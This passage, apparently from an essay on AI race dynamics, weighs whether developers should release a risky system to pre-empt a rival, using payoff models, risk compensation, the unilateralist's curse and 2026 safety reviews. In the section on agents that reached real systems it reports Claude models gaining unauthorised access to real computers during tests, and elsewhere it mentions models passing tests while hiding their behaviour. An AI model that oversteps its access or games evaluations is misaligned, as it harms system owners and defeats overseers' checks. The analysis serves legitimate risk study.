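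Tan accepted that no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that nobody could collect the money after an extinction. Tan therefore proposed that developers deposit money before they deploy, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. That seems more workable, but it doesn't quite match the equations, in which developers pay the penalty only when the AI turns out to be misaligned. A penalty for skipping certification would reduce the risk only as far as the certificate is a good test of safety.

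Sharing the prize would also help, since a company guaranteed half of it has no reason to be first. Better monitoring has mixed effects. A leader that learns its rival is far behind can take its time, but a laggard that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. This resembles the finding about narrow and wide leads in *Racing to the Precipice*.

The result is more hopeful in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where fear of catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable. This happens once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. According to Tan, the two models differ because the RAND players choose before the race has begun, when holding back can still persuade the other side to do the same.

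### Whether racing makes rivals race

The last point is central to *Against racing to AGI*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum opposed the view that a country, usually the United States, should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. At first they granted four of that view's assumptions:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else.
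3. It matters greatly who that is.
4. Some other country is racing or is likely to.

They described the choice with a small table of payoffs. The numbers show only which outcomes a country prefers, so their exact sizes mean little.

| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival holds back | Your payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, later revised to 3 | 2, later revised to 1 |

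With the first set of numbers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

They revised the 2 to a 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it in their work, before a stronger one replaces it. Discovering that a system is dangerous also helps little if competition keeps developers from stopping.

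The 4 became a 3 because being first may not bring lasting dominance. A rival could steal the weights or sabotage the project, and a small lead may not be enough to secure it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded from the revised table that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, this is right, because racing and holding back now have the same payoff if the rival holds back. But racing still has the higher payoff if the rival races, so the table alone gives no reason to hold back. The case against racing depends on your choice affecting the rival's, which the table does not show.

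Taken literally, the revised numbers show how much this could matter. If racing makes the rival certain to race, you get 1 by racing. If you hold back, you get 3 when the rival does too. Holding back is then better if it lowers the chance of the rival racing to below two thirds. This reasoning fails if the rival will race regardless, and they took no position on what a country should do in that case. They thought the case unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back can also use threats or agreements to restrain the other.

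In the engineers' terms, the claim is that a release could push d above c. If the release raised the rival's chance of building from 80% to 90%, the total risk would be over 30%, and the engineers would have created much of the danger they hoped to prevent.

Is anyone's rival still undecided? Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argued that China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The American government had even loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which is an odd thing to do in the middle of a race. They warned that American talk of a race might push China into one. (Two of them also wrote the earlier paper, so this isn't an independent opinion.)

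They may well be right about governments, but the engineers' rival is a company. Chinese AI companies have trailed the American leaders by months without any obvious national race, because powerful models are useful and profitable. A company like that may not need a rival's release to push it to build them. But it might hurry its work or win state support if its government came to see AI as a race for survival, and a spectacular foreign release could encourage that view.

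A developer whose restraint calms one rival can't assume that it calms them all. Rendall and colleagues cited a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed worries about safety. Most of those projects probably had little chance of success.

### Safer methods and more dangerous systems

Even a rival that copies the engineers' safety methods may not end up with a safer system. When a dangerous activity becomes safer, people often do more of it or do it less carefully, as drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes. Economists call this risk compensation. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* uses a very simple model to show that this response can cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement, or even outweigh it.

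In the model there is a single developer and no race. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses how powerful a system to deploy. Let A be the power of the system, measured by how much the developer would gain from it if all went well, and let v be the value of life without AI compared with a catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−A/S), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. More power lowers this chance and more safety work raises it. The developer chooses A to maximise

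$$e^{-A/S}\,(A+v)$$

The best choice is A = S − v, or no deployment at all if S is smaller than v. If life without AI is worth 1, the results are as follows:

| Safety work (S) | Power chosen (A) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

Every improvement in safety makes a catastrophe more likely, but the developer is acting rationally because its expected value rises each time. When there is little safety work, deployment isn't worth the risk, so nobody dies. Once the methods improve, the developer has a reason to deploy, and it then uses each further improvement to build a more powerful system. If life without AI were as bad as a catastrophe, the chance of survival would be 37% however much safety work people did. Safety work would raise that chance only if life without AI were worse than a catastrophe.

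The table exaggerates because it lets the developer gain without limit from extra power. Suppose instead that power beyond 3 is useless. Raising S from 4 to 10 then leaves the system unchanged and raises the chance of survival from 47% to 74%. Trammell compared this with aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Safer planes brought more flying, and at first more deaths. But the gains from flying recklessly are limited, so later improvements made each flight safer.

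As for which stage AI has reached, one reader replied that developers aren't holding back much at present, so a safety method gives them little new freedom to take risks. Trammell largely agreed but thought this could change once systems offered enormous benefits along with serious dangers, which is the situation the engineers are in. He didn't claim to know how large the effect would be for AI, and thought it is only partial in most fields. People also usually take a while to take advantage of an improvement, and everyone is safer in the meantime.

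The rival can cancel the benefit of the engineers' release by offsetting only part of the safety improvement. Suppose the release doesn't deter the rival at all, but gives it safety methods that would cut its risk from 30% to 20%. The total risk would then be 20.2%, compared with 24% without the release. If the rival gives up half of that improvement to build a more powerful system, its risk is 25% and the total returns to 24%.

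The engineers could reduce this problem by choosing what to share. A method that makes a moderately powerful system much safer, but does little for an extremely powerful one, gives the rival less reason to build the more powerful system. Tests that reveal danger are also less likely to backfire than methods that remove it, since bad results give a company a reason to stop.

### Evidence of a race to the top

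Some developers hope for a "race to the top", in which companies adopt each other's precautions because customers, staff and governments come to expect them. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that the company has to be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. If this argument is right, a release can lower the rival risk even when it takes no customers from rivals.

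The best evidence that rivals copy safety practices is the spread of written safety policies, which say what tests a company will run and what precautions it will take as its models grow more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. Within two years of Anthropic's policy, the practice had become normal among the leading Western developers.

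It is harder to say that any company's release caused rivals to adopt safety policies. Governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and companies made the Seoul promises to governments. A company can also publish a policy without releasing a dangerous system. The engineers might reply that rivals only copy the policies of a company with a leading product. That is plausible, and it would justify selling some successful product, though perhaps not the system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

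Rivals have also widely adopted training on human feedback, but companies would have wanted it anyway because it makes models more useful. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that it may also have made some of them comfortable releasing more capable models. Meta and Moonshot AI have put tighter limits on their recent models, but apparently at least partly for commercial reasons, so they too might have done so anyway.

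Precautions that take resources but bring in no revenue have spread less widely. By 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the leading models in ability, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still had weak safeguards against misuse.

Companies known for their safety work have sometimes cut back on it as well. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention reports that the company never gave the team the fifth of its computing power that it had promised. Tan took the closure as a sign that competition was weakening safety. The resignations or disputes inside the company might also have contributed, so this case doesn't prove much about competition.

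Competitive pressure is easier to see in arguments about regulation. Rendall and colleagues noted that opponents of AI rules, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. If a release makes a rival seem closer or a lead seem more valuable, it strengthens that argument. The release might then make the engineers' own precautions look like a handicap.

One reason abilities spread more easily than precautions is that outsiders can see them. Anyone can try a new model, and its scores on public tests appear within days. Outsiders can't see the dangerous version the company decided against, or the month it spent on another round of tests, so a rival that copies what it can see will copy the product without the extra testing. Publishing the tests and their results would make the precautions easier to copy, and customers could then ask the rival for the same.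 But the rival would still have to spend a month on them while the first company's product was already on sale.

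## Judging one's own system to be the safer one

The engineers supplied both figures that make releasing look safer than holding back: 5% for their own system and 30% for the rival's. They have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate either figure, and their company stands to gain if the first is low and the second is high. Premise 5 requires them to judge both risks well enough to act on their judgement.

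### How large an error reverses the decision

If their other guesses are right, a release lowers the total risk only if

$$p < 1-\frac{0.76}{0.85} \approx 0.106$$

If the developers' own system carries a risk of 10.6% instead of the estimated 5%, an error of slightly more than a factor of two, releasing it no longer lowers the overall risk. Overestimating the rival's danger by a factor of two has the same effect, as in the earlier case of containable accidents. Smaller errors in both estimates can also combine to reverse the result. If the true risks are 7.5% for their own system and 20% for the rival's, releasing carries a 16.75% risk and holding back carries 16%.

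An error about how dangerous AI is in general is less serious. As in the earlier case of bad news about both systems, the argument for release can survive even if AI is far more dangerous than the engineers thought, as long as they are right about how the two systems compare.

The engineers may not have a single estimate of the risk. Suppose they think it is 5% if their tests work, but 40% if the system has learned to pass the tests while hiding what it would do outside them. The decision depends only on the average of these figures, weighted by probability, which exceeds the 10.6% threshold once there is about a one in six chance that the tests have failed. Engineers who are 80% sure of their tests should therefore hold back, even though they think the risk is most likely 5%.

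Informed people can easily differ by this much. Soon after Karnofsky described Magma, his fairly cautious imaginary company, two forecasters estimated in a joint commentary Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One put it at 25% and the other at 56%. Each thought that a few more months of study might change the estimate a lot, the first to anywhere between 10% and 50% and the second to anywhere between 42% and 78%. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe were therefore 75% and 44%, which differ by a factor of 1.7 even though the two had worked on the question together. An error only somewhat larger than that would reverse the engineers' decision.

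### The unilateralist's curse

Even unbiased errors cause problems when several developers can each act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why with a simple model.

In a simple example, five developers could each release the same system. Releasing it has a true value to the world of −1, where 0 means no effect, so none of them should release it. They don't know the true value, and each one's estimate is that value plus an independent random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer wants only what is best for the world and releases if its estimate is above 0.

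A developer goes wrong only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five goes wrong is much higher:

$$1-(1-0.16)^5 \approx 0.58$$

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does so by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Nobody in this model is selfish, and the estimates are correct on average. The group errs because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. This problem does not arise when the release would do good, because one developer is enough to carry it out.

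Auctions have the same structure. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other potential bidder thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. Their restraint made no difference once Austin decided to do it, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

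Another of their cases is closer to the engineers' position. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the engineers' terms, his guess for the rival was too high and his guess for his own side was too low. (Bostrom and colleagues thought it perhaps too soon to say whether his decision was a mistake.)

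### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the developers to share their data and reasoning before any of them acts. For AI companies, this could mean revealing the secrets they are trying to protect, and they might still disagree afterwards.

A developer can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so it should ask what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. Bostrom and colleagues worked this out for acts whose true values are themselves normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer should act on any estimate above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two developers and to 1 for each of four. If four developers follow this rule, the chance that any of them carries out an act worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while an act worth +1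 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse therefore affects only those who fail to allow for it, and isn't a flaw in collective action itself. That is true, but Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people could often do the calculation. The engineers would need to know how many companies are in their position and how large everyone's errors tend to be.

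The remaining remedy is for each developer to keep its own opinion but act as the group decides, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". The developers might follow an existing law or take a vote. If the five developers release only when at least three are in favour, the chance of a mistake falls from 58% to 3%. Even letting one developer, chosen arbitrarily, decide for all five would cut it to 16%. American microbiologists deferred to a group decision in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. A developer that can't arrange a vote can imagine one and act on the likely result.

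It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that some people can't carry out a risky act because they thought it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among companies able to release powerful AI would leave out everyone who judged it too dangerous to build, and the billions of people who would live with the result.

### Where the curse doesn't apply

The curse applies only if restraint works when everyone practises it. If some other company is certain to release the same system next week, a developer achieves nothing by holding back and has no reason to worry that it is the most optimistic of the group. The engineers' situation is between these two cases, because they think the rival has an 80% chance of building its system.

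The curse can also work in reverse. Suppose a defence against the rival's system would be worth +1, but works only if all five careful developers take part. If each wrongly refuses 16% of the time, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them blocks it. The most pessimistic developer decides for everyone, so each should be slower to refuse. Bostrom and colleagues compared this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

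Their model also assumes that an act has the same value whoever carries it out. But AI companies release different systems, so the most optimistic company may be optimistic because its system really is safer. Its estimate is still likely to be too high, but random error may not fully explain its confidence.

Shared errors weaken the curse as well. If all five developers relied on the same faulty test, they would all make the same mistake, so the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 16% however many developers there were, and a vote would not reduce it.

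A more general objection is that history seems to favour people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to those papers presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history doesn't clearly support a rule of conformity, an admission that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites against them. They replied that we may remember the successes better, and that mavericks may have done good in the past because other pressures, such as deference to the Church, made people far too timid. An AI company with investors to satisfy is under little pressure of that kind and, if anything, is under pressure to release.

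### Careful developers with unsafe systems

Luck in training can leave the more careful company with the more dangerous system, and an example in the commentary on Magma shows how testing might reveal this. One firm has a 10% chance of building an AI that could be trusted with complete control of the future, and its less careful competitor has a 4% chance. Both chances are small because the standard is so high. The careful firm then tests its system, and more than half the time, the results lower its estimate that the system is trustworthy to below the competitor's 4%.

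This sounds odd, since the firm started well ahead, but the numbers can easily work out that way. Suppose the tests lower its estimate to 2% in 60% of cases and raise it to 22% in the rest:

$$0.60 \times 2\% + 0.40 \times 22\% = 10\%$$

The average is still 10%, as it must be if the original estimate was sound. But when success is unlikely to begin with, most honest tests will be disappointing. Here, the careful firm should give way to its competitor in three cases out of five, assuming only one of them can go ahead. If it gives way in those cases, the overall chance of success is 11.2%, compared with 10% if it goes ahead regardless.

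The odds are better in the engineers' case. Their 5% might be an average of a 2% risk in nine cases out of ten and a 32% risk in the tenth. Even then, the careful company would have the more dangerous system one time in ten, and it would have to notice this and admit it a few weeks before a launch.

To give way, the careful firm also has to know how likely its competitor's system is to be safe, which it can usually only guess from outside. This would be easier if the two firms had agreed beforehand to deploy whichever system turned out safer.

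### Several developers who each think they are the careful one

The rival's engineers may be reasoning the same way. They know their own precautions far better than they know anyone else's, so they may sincerely put their own risk at 5% and their competitor's at 30%. If both companies judge their own system to be the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose one system carries a 5% risk and the other 30%, and the only doubt is which is which. If the engineers are right that theirs is the safer one, releasing it lowers the total risk from 24% to 19.25%. If they have it backwards, releasing it raises the total risk from 4% to 31.75%. The increase if they are wrong is nearly six times the reduction if they are right, so they should be at least 85% sure that their system is safer before releasing it.

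The engineers can't get that confidence from feeling careful if the engineers at the other company feel the same way. If they start from an even chance that their company is the safer one, they need evidence about six times as likely to turn up if it is the safer one as if it is the more dangerous one. With five companies, each convinced that it is the safest, they start from a one-in-five chance and need evidence about 23 times as likely to turn up if their company is the safest as if it isn't.

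Sacrifices made for safety are better evidence that a company is careful than its sincerity is, since a careless company is less likely to make them. The AI blogger thezvi reproduced a reply from Dario Amodei to the critic Nathan Calvin that makes this sort of case for Anthropic. Amodei said that the company had withheld a powerful class of models from general release between February and June 2026 while it strengthened their safeguards, and that this had probably given up a good part of its lead. Its filters against biological weapons were strict enough that competitors cited them when marketing their own models.

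Calvin's own list included enormous purchases of computing power and a weakened safety policy. Amodei described some of the items as ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled a few others better. An outsider could read both lists and still not know how safe Anthropic's next system will be. Restraint that requires sacrifice is some evidence about a company's motives, but a well-meaning company can still train a dangerous system.

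### How high to set the bar

Karnofsky responded to this bias by calling for a high bar for releasing a system that carries a real risk of catastrophe. He didn't put a number on the bar, but the engineers could, for example by doubling their estimate of their own risk and halving their estimate of the rival's before comparing the options. The estimates would then be 10% and 15%. Holding back would carry a 12% risk and releasing would carry 16.75%. To pass this test, they would have to get their own estimate, before doubling, down from 5% to about 2.4%.

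The obvious objection to this rule is that refusing to act on one's best estimate is also a choice. If the original guesses were right, the rule leaves the world with a 24% risk of catastrophe instead of 19.25%. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the difference is 380 million expected deaths, which is a lot to accept for the sake of modesty. A developer could also use such a rule to avoid blame.

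The risk the rule adds when the guesses are right must be weighed against the risk it prevents when they are wrong. If the true figures are 10% and 15%, the rule prevents a release that would have added 4.75 percentage points to the total risk, exactly as much as the rule adds when the guesses are right. The rule is therefore worth having if the engineers' guesses are more likely than not to be wrong in their own favor by that much.

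In principle, engineers who know that they tend to be overconfident need no special rule, because they should correct their estimates and act on the corrected ones. But the people making the correction would also be the ones who want to launch, and they could always find a reason why the correction doesn't apply this time. A company can reduce the problem by choosing a rule years before it has a product to sell, or by having somebody else make the estimates.

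### Self-assessments and outside reviews in 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed estimates of the danger from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on a series of claims, including that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The report also lists ways the case might fail, such as models being better at acting covertly than the company believes, or realising more often that they are being tested.

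Anthropic has raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same document disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats for about eleven months, which the article presents as more serious. A developer that counts a safeguard towards its 5% has to be sure that the safeguard is switched on.

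METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. In February, Anthropic had also rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's document didn't adequately support this rating. METR reviewed the August version in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

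In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment rating on METR's behalf. According to thezvi's summary, they questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

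Another dispute shows how much can depend on where a company sets a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI plausibly makes its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that the models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

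Anthropic had said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already had. A few days later, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't cross its threshold for automated research.

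In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed that the new model's misalignment risk was still low, but objected that Anthropic couldn't be confident about the research threshold so soon after METR's findings. METR's estimate was for a somewhat different internal model, so the two documents don't flatly contradict each other.

Outsiders can't easily settle whether a developer's system is the safer one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details might help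 others go faster. A developer worried about rivals has a real reason for secrecy, but secrecy also makes its estimates harder to criticize.

These reviews mostly support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, though they are more critical of the arguments and thresholds behind it. Where METR disagreed, it usually thought Anthropic had been too complacent. But the reviews come from one reviewer and cover one company. The engineers also need to know whether their own risk is 5% or 11%, and words such as "low" are too vague for that, because many people would call both figures low, or neither.

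The people who write the assessments don't always trust the companies either. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quoted Robinson's complaint that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff, but Robinson knew better than most how OpenAI reached its published conclusions.

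### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents from two companies known for their safety research broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July, as described earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

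The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, and they are weak evidence about what a released model would do, but they are much better evidence that a developer can be wrong about its own controls.

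Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records for such cases and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. That incident happened in January, before Anthropic rated its misalignment risk as very low in February. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

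Anthropic's early explanation was also too favourable to the company. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The set-up was faulty, but that explains only how Claude could reach those systems, not why it didn't stop when there were signs that they were real.

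The engineers should probably raise the estimate for their own system after incidents like these, since their 5% presumably assumes that their controls work. It is harder to say whether they should also raise the estimate for their rival's. A careless company might have had more incidents and never looked for them. Anthropic found its fourth incident partly because it had invited an outside reviewer, and a company that invites no reviewers may have a cleaner public record.

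A fair comparison would need the same people to run the same tests on both systems, but the rival's system isn't finished. At best, the engineers can have someone independent compare their system with the rival's earlier models, and then guess how much the next one will differ.

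## Waiting, restricted release and agreements

The engineers have compared releasing their system now with never releasing it. They could also keep working on it during the eight months before the rival catches up, let only a few trusted customers use it, or seek an agreement with the rival. Premise 6 holds only if release is less risky than any of these.

### How long to wait

Consider a developer in a worse position than the engineers. Its own risk is 20% today, and safety work divides that risk by e (about 2.72) every six months. A rival with a 40% risk has a steady 3% chance of finishing its system in any given month. Whichever company releases first stops the other for good. If the developer plans to release after T months, the total risk is

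$$R(T) = 0.40\,(1-e^{-0.03T}) + 0.20\,e^{-T/6}\,e^{-0.03T}$$

The first term covers cases where the rival finishes first and its system causes a catastrophe. The second covers cases where the developer finishes first and its own system causes one. The total risk is 20% if the developer releases at once and 40% if it never releases.

To find the best date, compare what the developer gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. If its own risk is now p, safety work is removing p/6 a month. But there is a 3% chance each month that the rival gets in first, which would replace a risk of p with one of 40%. Waiting pays as long as

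$$\frac{p}{6} > 0.03\,(0.40-p)$$

This stops being true when p reaches about 6%, after roughly seven months. The total risk of that plan is 12.6%, even with a 19% chance that the rival finishes first.

The exact release date has little effect on the total risk, which depends much more on the rival's speed. Waiting three months gives a total risk of 14.5%, and waiting a year gives 14%. Even waiting 22 months is slightly better than releasing immediately.

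| Rival's chance of finishing, per month | Best time to wait | Own risk at release | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 months | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| 3% | 7 months | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| 6% | 4 months | 10.6% | 16.6% |
| 10% | 7 weeks | 15% | 19% |
| 17% or more | None | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the rival will finish in about six months on average, and the developer should release immediately. Slow safety work is as harmful as a fast rival. If the developer's risk took a year to shrink by the same factor, the best plan would carry a total risk of 16.6%, the same as with a rival twice as fast.

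A developer that knew exactly when its rival would launch could keep its own system ready, go on improving it and release it the day before, which would cut the total risk to only about 3%. No company gets such reliable warning, and a rival that learned of the plan might rush, but the drop in risk shows how valuable it is to know what competitors are doing.

The example assumes that the first release stops everyone else, which is the assumption most favourable to haste. If the rival will build its system regardless, the developer can't prevent anything by going early, and more safety work simply makes its own system less dangerous. (Waiting does delay any help the system could give to defenders, and it leaves a finished system sitting where somebody might steal it.)

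The engineers are in between, since they expect an early release to deter the rival some of the time. If their safety work goes as fast as in the example, a six-month wait would cut their own risk from 5% to 1.8%. The wait would be worthwhile as long as it raised the remaining probability, d, from 50% to no more than 59%. They would still be two months ahead of the rival, but by then its investors might have committed the money.

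### A developer in a hurry and a developer that doesn't mind

Two companies can follow the same timetable for different reasons. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes a "rushed reasonable developer" from a situation of "limited political will". The rushed developer shares your beliefs and values but has a competitor close behind. With limited political will, the developer cares much less about the risks than you do and makes concessions only because staff and others can pressure it.

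The timing rule was written for the rushed developer. Suppose a less concerned company considers each month of delay as bad as one extra percentage point of risk, because of lost sales. In the example, it would release after three and a half months, with its own risk still at 11%. A company that cared only about reducing the risk, but faced a rival twice as fast, would release at almost the same time, and both would say that they couldn't wait any longer.

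The two companies would behave differently if the rival disappeared. The company that cares only about risk would continue its safety work as long as it could reduce the risk further. The other would still release its system once that system's risk fell to 6%. A company that blames its competitors for its haste should therefore slow down when they do.

The distinction also affects what a delay achieves. A rushed reasonable developer spends the time on whatever reduces risk most for the effort involved, so it benefits from both extra months and safety methods that take less effort. Redwood Research adds that better capabilities might also give such a developer more time to spend on safety, though this effect is weaker than it seems because advances spread to other companies.

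A company acting under pressure has a reason to do whatever satisfies the people pressing it. If employees are upset about a minor problem, it may fix that and leave a worse one alone. An outside assessor has to concentrate on points they can justify to an audience. A company that waits three more months might therefore end up with a more convincing report about an equally dangerous system.

Redwood Research doubts that the law could simply cap the risk, because it expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year. A government that believed either figure probably wouldn't spend time choosing between them. If a company assessed its risk as below a legal limit, Redwood would be inclined to distrust the assessment. This is an opinion about the future, but it gives the engineers a good reason not to treat compliance as proof that they have waited long enough.

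### When waiting itself kills people

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence includes models in which waiting is harmful even without a rival. He counted only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average and might live for 1,400 if all goes well. About one person in 40 dies each year while everyone waits for safer AI.

A reader who reproduced one of these models tried an initial risk of 50%, with safety work removing 5% of the remaining risk each year. Under the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32%, after nearly nine years. Waiting until then gives a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for launching at once. Another year of work would cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but the expected benefit lost by people who died during that year would roughly offset the gain.

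Even a calculation that gives no weight to future generations can favour several years of delay. But many people would find it strange to release a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone, particularly when waiting a few more decades could bring that chance close to zero.

The same reader compared two bargains. In the first, there is a 32% chance that everybody dies, and otherwise everybody gets a very long life. In the second, 32% of people are certain to die so that the rest can have very long lives. The two bargains have equal value under the model. The reader called the second plainly awful and the first, if anything, worse, because it could leave no future generations at all. This is a strong objection to treating the model as a complete ethics. Someone who accepts its narrow viewpoint can still use it to work out what would be lost by delay.

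The three-year wait won't restart each year if safety keeps improving. The rule is to launch when the risk falls to 32%, and a year of progress brings that day closer. The reader also wondered whether the launch would ever happen, since people next year will also have 40 years left on average. That worry would be justified if safety work had stalled, but then under the model there would be no reason to wait in the first place.

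If the engineers wait, the rival may release its system first, and people may die whom the engineers' system could have saved. Their calculation counts only catastrophes and omits these deaths, so on Bostrom's view it slightly overstates the case for waiting. But the rival would supply many of the same benefits a few months later, so most of those deaths shouldn't count against a short delay.

### Letting some people use it first

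A restricted release can provide some of the benefits of a release while the developer waits. Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security holes before the public could use it. In September 2026, OpenAI instead made GPT-6 Astra available to ordinary customers, but the model refused advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

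Anthropic restricted who could use the model, while OpenAI mainly restricted what most people could do with it. An attacker who can't reach a model can't misuse it, however easily its refusals could be bypassed. OpenAI's approach depends on refusals and filters holding up against millions of users, but it lets the company earn far more money and compete for the rival's customers.

Suppose the engineers allow only trusted defenders to use their system. This might lower their own risk to 2%, but with fewer customers to win over, the release might reduce the rival's chance of building only from 80% to 70%. If the defenders also use their head start to cut the rival risk from 30% to 25%, the total is

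$$1-0.98\,(1-0.70\times0.25) \approx 0.19$$

That is about the same as the 19.25% they hoped for from a full release, and the risk from their own system is less than half as large. If the defenders achieve nothing, the total is 22.6%, still below the 24% for holding back. The engineers could also widen access later, once they have seen how the system behaves.

Restricting access does little to prevent theft of the weights, which are on the company's computers either way. It makes distillation harder because the company has fewer accounts to watch, although one careless partner can still lose an access key or sell its logs. It hardly changes the danger of imitation, because once the partners know what the system can do, competitors will soon know that such a system is possible and may hurry just as they would after a full release.

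The developer must also choose its partners. A large software company can patch its products for everyone, so a short list of partners may protect many people. But a small hospital that isn't on the list has to wait for somebody else to find its flaws. OpenAI's filters could also block a defender as easily as an attacker. Hugging Face was blocked this way when it sought help from closed models in July.

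### What makes an agreement hold

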